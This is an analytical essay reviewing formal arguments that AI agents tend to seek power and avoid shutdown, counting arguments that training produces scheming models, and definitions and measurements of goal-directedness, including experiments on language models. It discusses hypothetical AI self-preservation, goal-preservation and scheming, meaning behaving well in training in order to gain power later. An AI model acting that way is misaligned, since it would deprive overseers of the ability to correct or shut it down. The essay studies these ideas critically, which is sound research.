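Omohundro and Bostrom thought that a forecaster could predict much about an agent that maximizes expected utility without knowing what it values, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more power. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to prove this idea mathematically. Their theorems are sound, but they apply to goals chosen at random, which is not how anyone chooses an AI's goals.

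### A choice with four endings

An agent can stop for good in state S, or move to a junction from which it can go to A, B or C and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up. The forecaster doesn't know how much it values each ending and treats the four utilities as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each ending is then equally likely to be the best, so

P(the best ending is A, B or C) = 3/4

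and the agent moves on with probability 3/4. With k endings beyond the junction the probability is k/(k + 1), which is 99.9% for a thousand endings. If S stands for being switched off, this looks like a prediction that most agents will avoid it.

The agent's control over where it goes matters as much as the number of endings. If chance rather than the agent picked among A, B and C, the expected utility of moving on would be the average of their three utilities. If the distribution is symmetric, the utility of S is equally likely to be above or below that average, so the probability of moving on drops to 1/2.

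*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a general version of the 3/4 result. It used Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy chooses actions that collect as much reward as possible.

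Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require independent draws, because they define "most" by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose the rewards are 10 for S, 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The agent stops in S. But of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states, only 6 put the 10 on S. In the other 18, the agent moves on. They count an action as optimal for most reward functions if, in every such set of shuffled reward functions, it is optimal for at least as many as the alternative is.

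The proof requires a symmetry in the environment. Once some states have swapped names, the options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other. Here, swapping S and A turns "stop in S" into "go to A", which the agent can do after moving on. So if a reward function favors stopping, exchanging its rewards for S and A produces one that favors moving on. The reverse is not always true, because a reward function that ranks B highest favors moving on both before and after the exchange. The reward functions that favor stopping therefore never outnumber those that favor moving on.

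Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from it across a range of reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in S averages 1/2. An agent at the junction gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4.

These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so for agents that maximize long-run average reward, most reward functions favor avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends the game in one fixed state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to those states favor staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real score.

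The paper acknowledges several limits. Trained policies are rarely optimal, and agents in the real world seldom see the full state of their environment. The paper only conjectures that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. A footnote adds that the count gives every shuffle equal weight, although some reward functions may be much more likely to arise than others. Most of the later criticism expands on the point in that footnote.

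Turner and a coauthor later dropped the assumption that agents act optimally. The result needs only a decision procedure that can be retargeted, meaning that moving the high numbers to other outcomes changes which outcomes the agent brings about. For example, an agent that picks two of the four endings at random and goes to the better one is not choosing optimally, but across the 24 shuffles it still ends up in S only a quarter of the time.

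Turner has since become one of the sharpest critics of how people use these theorems, and he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he rejects the common expectation that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get reward. In the algorithms he discusses, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network. A robot rewarded for each parcel it delivers gets better at delivering parcels, but that doesn't mean it wants the reward.

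The theorem still holds if "reward function" means whatever the agent itself values. But in that case, counting the reward functions that programmers could write down doesn't help predict what a trained network will value.

### Power without knowing the goal

Tarsney tries to state the general idea without the special assumptions of reinforcement learning. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. He represents complete ignorance of the agent's goal by drawing its utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling the utilities among the outcomes must not change how likely that assignment of utilities is, the distribution must not rule out any pattern of utilities, and the agent must, with probability 1, prefer some outcomes to others.

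Tarsney defines power by the lotteries that an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways and asks how a random agent would choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one:

| What the more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
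|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | More likely to choose power |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | Almost certain to choose power |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with outcomes swapped, and some more | At least as likely to choose power |
| A copy with outcomes swapped, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | More likely to choose power |

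These results hold for every distribution that meets his three conditions. Survival roughly fits the first row if a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same lottery it would have gotten if destroyed.

The third row is weaker because extra options can be useless. Suppose one path gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. The other path offers a choice of two lotteries, both of which make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1. Outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries. The second path has more options, but only an agent that prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1 benefits from them. Agents with random goals therefore take each path half the time.

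Most real choices don't fit any row, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney gives an example that works for any number of outcomes. With four, one path lets the agent veto an outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other path lets it favor an outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2 while the others have 1/6 each. The better path depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

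| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the favor |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal can't tell which kind of agent it is, so they can't tell which path gives it more useful power. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that random agents always tend toward the higher one. To predict such choices, a forecaster has to know something about where the agent's utilities come from.

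The problem disappears for absolute power, which would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer, however easy or hard to please, could do better than that. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects the argument to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

Even these agents have to compare seeking power with cooperating with people. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and a failed attempt to gain power at 0. If it expects 0.3 from cooperating, it makes the attempt whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if it expects 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. In a world of many strong rivals, the chance may be small and the attempt may require giving up other things the agent wants, so the theorems predict little. How concentrated power will be when such systems exist can't be derived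 from a definition of power.

Gaining power in this sense also doesn't have to mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. To show that an AI would take power away from people, the argument also needs the premise that the AI and people want different things and won't defer to each other.

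### What random desires favor

Gallow is more skeptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would do in particular decisions. Unlike Tarsney, he lets the agent care about what it does along the way as well as the final outcome. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike stopping to seize resources.

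If Sia's desires are random and she makes a single decision between two acts, with no later choices, she is exactly as likely to prefer one act as the other. This is true even if one act is "take over the world" and the other is "dance". The opening example gave the same result when chance was in control.

Gallow finds three biases. One is that Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance when she has three or more options. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several random utilities, and averages tend to be middling, so an act with a sure result is more often either the best or the worst option. The effect can be modest. In one of his illustrations, the chances of choosing three acts that leave different amounts to chance are 38%, 33% and 29%.

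She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this second bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. They may be right about what rationality demands, but the forecast is about agents that rank futures by their present utilities, and such an agent will count the loss before it drops the goal.

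The third bias is toward acts that lead to more choices later, for the same reason that the agent at the junction had an advantage. Gallow warns against confusing this with a bias toward survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

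None of the three biases would obviously lead Sia to harm people. Eliminating humanity might remove a threat to her future choices, but other deliberating agents also create choices for her, and humanity's response to an attack would be hard to predict. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He calls for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

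*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers one reply to Gallow that doesn't rely on random desires. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever the AI's goal is. This gives the direction of the incentive, but the paper concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The agent with the off switch also had an incentive to disable it, but left it alone when the drawbacks of trying were too great.

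### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

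The first claim is the easiest to defend, but *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that it depends on what it means for something to promote a goal. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow thinks being a billionaire would help him, but he values his time more than the money.

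An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the second. Most people seek some money and influence, but hardly any seek permanent control over humanity. Thorstad argues that the argument must show more than misalignment, because an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to people losing control, or that wants something else so much that it outweighs that loss.

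He accepts that training can instill the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he doubts that such mistakes would grow into catastrophic ones, since language models understand human morality much better than these simple agents did. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because the model was answering a question about a situation it wasn't in, and a system can understand what people want without having the goal of providing it.

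Thorstad's objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues are more persuasive. The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could do both without disempowering anyone. The argument that agents would disempower people also needs Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources, for which they give little support.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can't leave, in which it might count sheep. In the opening example, replace S with a Dreamland of 100 states. If all 103 utilities are independent draws, then

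P(the best state is A, B or C) = 3/103 ≈ 3%

and the agent almost certainly goes to Dreamland. If the theorem predicts real behavior, developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender will want to answer that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as nearly the same. That seems right, but it means that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent does. The forecaster has to know which differences the agent cares about, and that is already knowledge of its goal.

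His last objection is to the shuffling. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her is best in only a quarter of the ways to shuffle those numbers. Adding more crimes to the list shrinks that share but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime. The shuffled values would matter only if the person could easily have ended up with them, and their upbringing made some values far more likely than others.

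Because of these objections, Thorstad thinks writers can't derive power-seeking from very few assumptions about AI, though many have hoped to. A good argument, in his view, will need substantive premises about how a system is built, how well it learns values and what it learns them from. He also thinks writers need to say what they mean by power, since an agent can seek power in Turner's sense in order to help people.

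The same standard applies to his own reassurances. He writes that a superintelligence with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about what training produces, and the conclusion would help only if the system cared about it.

### Counting the ways to deceive

The arguments so far are about how many possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. A related kind of argument counts the models that training might produce. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, makes an argument of this kind when it claims that more paths lead to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. The researcher Joe Carlsmith later set out the reasoning in a report on scheming, his word for when an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

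A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well until training is over is the best way to pursue it. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

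Belrose and Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that performs well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are more of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should produce networks that memorize.

They work out the numbers for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

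19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these functions fail on nearly every other problem. The trained network nonetheless learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

Networks that fail in this way aren't hard to find. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those of normally trained networks, one of which scored 98.5% on new data. In normal training, stochastic gradient descent reached a good solution even though it passed close to many bad ones.

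Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favor any possibility should give them all the same probability. The answer then depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as it did with Dreamland. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random straight line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until someone specifies how to draw the line. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

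### Replies to the parody

Hubinger replied that a good counting argument counts settings of a network's weights, not functions. Many different settings can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. Suppose a tiny network has 20 weights, each either 0 or 1. A simple function might fix only 5 of the weights and leave the other 15 free, while a complicated one fixes 15 and leaves 5 free:

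settings for the simple function = 2^15 = 32,768

settings for the complicated function = 2^5 = 32

One simple function then has about as many parameter settings as a thousand complicated ones combined. Counting settings can explain why networks learn to add instead of memorizing, so the parody doesn't refute this kind of counting argument.

It is much less clear whether this version still predicts scheming. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that it does, because "pursue some long-term goal" is a simple specification and almost any goal fits it, since a schemer with any goal gives the right answers in training. The commenter grants that deception takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts somewhat against schemers. Turner argues that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do the count. Hubinger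 agrees that this understanding is lacking, so his version only describes what a good argument would need.

Another reply is that overfitting was once a serious problem, and researchers had to discover techniques to avoid it. They haven't yet had the same opportunity with scheming. This is a good reason not to assume that scheming will be prevented without similar work, but it can't be used to estimate how likely scheming is.

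The parody succeeds against the simple form of the argument, which infers that a bad result is likely because there are many bad possibilities. It gives much weaker support to Belrose and Pope's own conclusion, that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because a probability can be low only if there is evidence for that too. They need evidence about which solutions training tends to produce, and they sketch it only briefly. For example, they suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply when it sees a chance to escape.

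### How training selects

The probability that training produces a model with a certain kind of goal is the product of two quantities:

P(goal) = number of weight settings with that goal × average chance that training ends at one of them

A counting argument estimates how many settings give a model each kind of goal and assumes that training is equally likely to end at any of them. Suppose there are a million times as many settings with dangerous goals as with safe ones. If training is 100 million times as likely to end at any given safe setting as at any given dangerous one, the model is about 99% likely to be safe. If it is only 10,000 times as likely, the probability is about 1%. For a large model, nobody knows the ratio of dangerous to safe settings or how much training favors one kind over the other.

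People on both sides nearly agree about this in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter thinks that only a tiny share of random superintelligent networks would be friendly, but adds that nearly all the work is in figuring out how training details change those odds. The post's writer compares the argument to counting DNA sequences. Hardly any of the sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs. The writer accepts a count as some evidence, but gives it less weight the further it is from how developers train real systems.

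In simple cases, experiments can measure how training selects among rules that fit the data. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless other rules would also have fit those levels, but training produced the intended one once the data distinguished it from "go right".

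The coin agent was far too simple to deceive anyone. A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever the researchers put it, so moving the coin wouldn't distinguish a schemer from an honest agent. If a model acquires its goals before it can plan such a deception, ordinary training data can still correct them. But if it learns to deceive first, its behavior in training no longer reveals its goal, and the outcome depends on which goal gradient descent favors among those that fit the training data equally well.

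## Whether agency and goals can be defined precisely enough to use

The agent that ran past the coin seems to have learned the goal "go right" instead of "get the coin". But both goals predicted the same moves in its original training levels, so it isn't obvious what made either one the agent's goal. One could also say it had no goal, only a habit of moving right. Forecasts about agents rely on such distinctions, and researchers have proposed several definitions to make them exact.

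People have been trying for decades to define agency precisely. In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that the term "agent" "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition", a remark that *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) finds the definitions in the literature "not particularly controversial", but its own working definition is broad enough to include bacteria, because it requires only that something perceives, acts and has goals of any kind.

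Three cases help compare the more demanding definitions. A thermostat turns on a heater when a room is colder than 20°C. A chess program searches through possible moves and plays the best one it finds. A language model is told to reach a marked square on a grid, moving one step at a time.

### Goals as a way to predict behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that treating it as a rational agent helps people predict what it does. He called this method of prediction the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which predicts what a system will do from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

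Someone who expects a chess program to protect its queen is taking the intentional stance, and will usually be right without reading the program's code. The stance also works for the language model as long as the model keeps heading for the square. The stance works badly for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artifact for which the stance makes sense.

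Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule that links what it senses to what it does. They call it an agent if the best description is a goal, together with the assumption that it mostly takes the best available action. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the behavior) = P(behavior, if an agent) / [P(behavior, if an agent) + P(behavior, if a device)]

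Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. As an agent, the triangle could want any one of the balloons, while as a device it could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it.

| The triangle's path | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
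| Straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random steps | 12 to 1 for a device |

The results mostly match intuition, but they depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues added agents that can change their goals to the hypotheses, and then it looked very much like an agent.

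This method gives nearly a tie for the thermostat, because "if it's cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". A game-playing program usually counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network in AlphaGo that suggests moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at go" is short. By the same reasoning, the language model would count as an agent if its moves fit the task.

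The paper's title calls this definition relative, and mathematically it depends on the observer's computing power. An observer with unlimited computing power could consider devices whose rules contain a complete planning program. Any agent could then also be described as a device, and the description would grow by no more than the length of that program. The distinction between agents and devices is sharpest for observers with too little computing power to use such descriptions, which usually includes people.

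### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, they argue, a method that looks only at what a system does could mistake it for an agent that wants to stop the water. Under their definition, the rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

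Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so

P(cheese, if it goes right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left gives only 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two numbers trade places. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left meets the definition.

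Experiments of this kind can also separate means from ends. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, and the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it had cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision in a system and what each decision is for. One of the assumptions is that every agent maximizes expected utility after each change, so the theorem can't help establish that a trained network is a maximizer.

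The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the network together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network alone, whose weights no longer change.

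A chess program that searches would adapt if someone gave it new rules under which checkmate loses the game, while a network that had only memorized good moves would keep playing the same way. The language model's weights are fixed too, but people can tell it about a change. If it adjusts after reading in the prompt that the command "left" now moves it right, it seems to meet the definition without any retraining.

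### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by where it ends up. Such a system, in a phrase that Kenton and colleagues quote, "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations".

A room with a thermostat and a heater fits this well. It ends up near 20°C whether it starts at 5°C or 15°C, even if someone opens a window for a while. A chess program and its board move toward positions where the program has won, at least against weaker players. The language model and its grid fit if the model reaches the square from most starting points.

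Altair describes optimization as something steering a system into a smaller region of its possible states. A ball rolling into a valley seems to fit this description. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists a ball rolling down a hill among the cases that a good definition should make sense of, along with biological evolution, the entire universe, and a bottle cap that keeps water in its bottle. The hope is that a formal definition would let researchers examine a machine learning system and determine whether it contains an optimizer.

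Flint also proposes that one should be able to redirect the system toward a different target, a requirement that might exclude the ball. Kenton and colleagues object that he doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. Redirectability doesn't obviously identify the agent, because changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. Someone who worries only about where the world is heading may not need this distinction, but developers who want to correct the system do, because they have to decide which part to change.

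### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea but replace the choice between agent and non-agent with a score. They ask how much better someone can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

score = average of [log P(action, if it pursues the goal) − log (1 / number of possible actions)]

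For a single decision, the prediction comes from a model in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β stands for competence, and researchers choose whichever value predicts the behavior best. With several decisions, they add the scores up.

Suppose a mouse runs toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the score is

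0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Every behavior fits some utility function, so the score is informative only if researchers restrict what the utility can depend on. If it could depend on the actions themselves, every fully predictable system would get the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. Researchers would learn more by scoring it on whether it reaches the marked square.

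A reliable thermostat, scored on room temperature, gets up to 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A chess program choosing among 30 legal moves could score up to ln 30, or 3.4, per move. The thermostat's maximum is lower only because it has fewer options.

The score measures how much evidence there is that a system is aiming at something, rather than how strongly it is aiming. MacDermott and colleagues show this with an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff while the wind pushes it around. When they enlarged the target area, the best possible agent for that target scored lower, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of having tried. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores as high as one that always gets it, although they mention a small change to the formula that would make the first mouse's score negative.

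They also prove a result that could be useful for monitoring. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's outcome. Observers can therefore find evidence of a long plan before it ends, provided they measure the right things tomorrow.

### Where the definitions disagree

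| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model with a task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Barely an agent | Agent | Agent while it stays on task | How to compare predictions exactly |
| Agent or device | About even | Agent | Probably an agent | What the system would do in other circumstances |
| Would adapt | Not an agent, except together with its designers | Agent if it can use new rules | Agent if it adjusts to changes described in the prompt | How strongly it pursues a goal |
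| Optimizing system | Yes, with the heater and room | Yes, with the board | Yes, if it succeeds from most starting points | Which part is the agent |
| Goal-directedness score | Highest possible for two options | High | Depends on the outcome measured | Goals nobody thought to measure |

Definitions of agency disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent because they address different questions, not because anyone is unsure how a thermostat works. Church's and Turing's definitions of computation turned out to agree, but definitions of agency still conflict even on one of the simplest machines anyone has proposed as an agent.

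The definitions also differ in how well they would handle the agent that ran past the coin. A score based on the agent's behavior in training can't show which of the two possible goals it had. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that testing how a system responds to changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish its true goals from goals that only happen to predict its behavior well.

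### Measurements on language models

A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able, and none of these definitions cleanly separates the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

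Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimeters high, and a model that should be able to build an 18-centimeter tower builds a 17-centimeter one. It scores 2/3 because it added 2 of the 3 centimeters it should have been able to add over the random result. A weak model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, as would a thermostat that always does the one thing it can do. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a system is powerful or dangerous.

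To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on the parts of a task. In one task, models had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure blocks as often as they liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%. The researchers first recorded how accurately a model estimated a single block's height when that was the whole task. They then simulated how high its towers would be if it estimated every block's height that accurately. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, and building them despite random disturbances.

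The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three to five blocks and 30 random seeds per task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got four readings between 9.65 and 11.32 centimeters, too close together to rank reliably. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so and built poorly matched towers.

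GPT-4o's results show why separating effort from ability matters. It built a given arrangement of blocks almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, so its score was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. The score also roughly matched how persistently most of the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

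Long conversations can make models perform worse, but length wasn't the main cause of the low scores. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal very well, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it would miss goals that nobody asked for, which are the ones that people who forecast catastrophe worry about most.

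The results are also old, from tests run in March and April 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the simulated environment's responses. Some models can now finish software tasks that take people a day, and these must be much better at combining their skills.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked one model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with few walls or many. They showed it the whole grid. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in all.

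The model chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and had more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence that the model wasn't following one of the simplest habits, such as always going right.

In further tests they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. This comes close to the experiment needed to apply Kenton and colleagues' definition, because removing the door changed the effect of picking up the key and the model mostly adapted.

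The agent didn't adapt completely. Without the door, 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When Arghal and colleagues gave it two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

The model was capable of avoiding the detours, since it handled the harder version with the door perfectly. Perhaps it has learned from games and stories that keys are worth having. If so, it resembles the agent that learned to go right, though its habit is much weaker. A forecaster who described it simply as wanting to reach the square would predict most of its moves, but not the detours.

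Arghal and colleagues also studied the model's internal activity with probes, which are small networks trained to read information from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The activity contained more information about the overall layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. Such a map could help researchers tell a model that is heading for the wrong place from one that is mistaken about where it is. But finding the goal square on the map doesn't show that reaching it is the model's goal, because the model would need the same information to avoid it.

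### Whether there is one definition to find

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model.

One of their reasons is that goals can always be described in more detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It might want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Researchers can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for something else, but they can never test them all. This is a good argument against looking for a single true description of a goal. It matters less to a developer who needs to know whether a system will resist shutdown, because most of the remaining descriptions may imply the same answer.

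MacDermott and colleagues also imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese. Wandering at random is then as good as any other strategy, so their score is zero whether or not the mouse wants cheese. They say that this lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals. An experimenter can test whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some in the maze.

Competition between agents is a more serious problem. If two mice are competing for cheese in a maze and one sees the other turn away from it, the first has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The usual models treat everything outside a single agent as an environment with fixed probabilities. Game theory offers alternatives, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits what anyone can measure outside simple experiments, because real AI systems deal with people and with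 one another.

Detecting goal-directedness from a network's internal activity also requires a definition of it. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss an attempt by Xu and Rivera to train classifiers for this purpose. Xu and Rivera used examples from networks that were rewarded either rarely or often, and treated the rarely rewarded ones as goal-directed. The classifiers' accuracy therefore depends on how well rare rewards indicate goal-directedness.

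Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, goes further and treats agency as a choice of model instead of a property of the system. One of his examples is a slime mold, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it as a network of tubes that correct their own errors:

change in a tube's density = α × (target − density) + β × (sum of differences from neighboring tubes)

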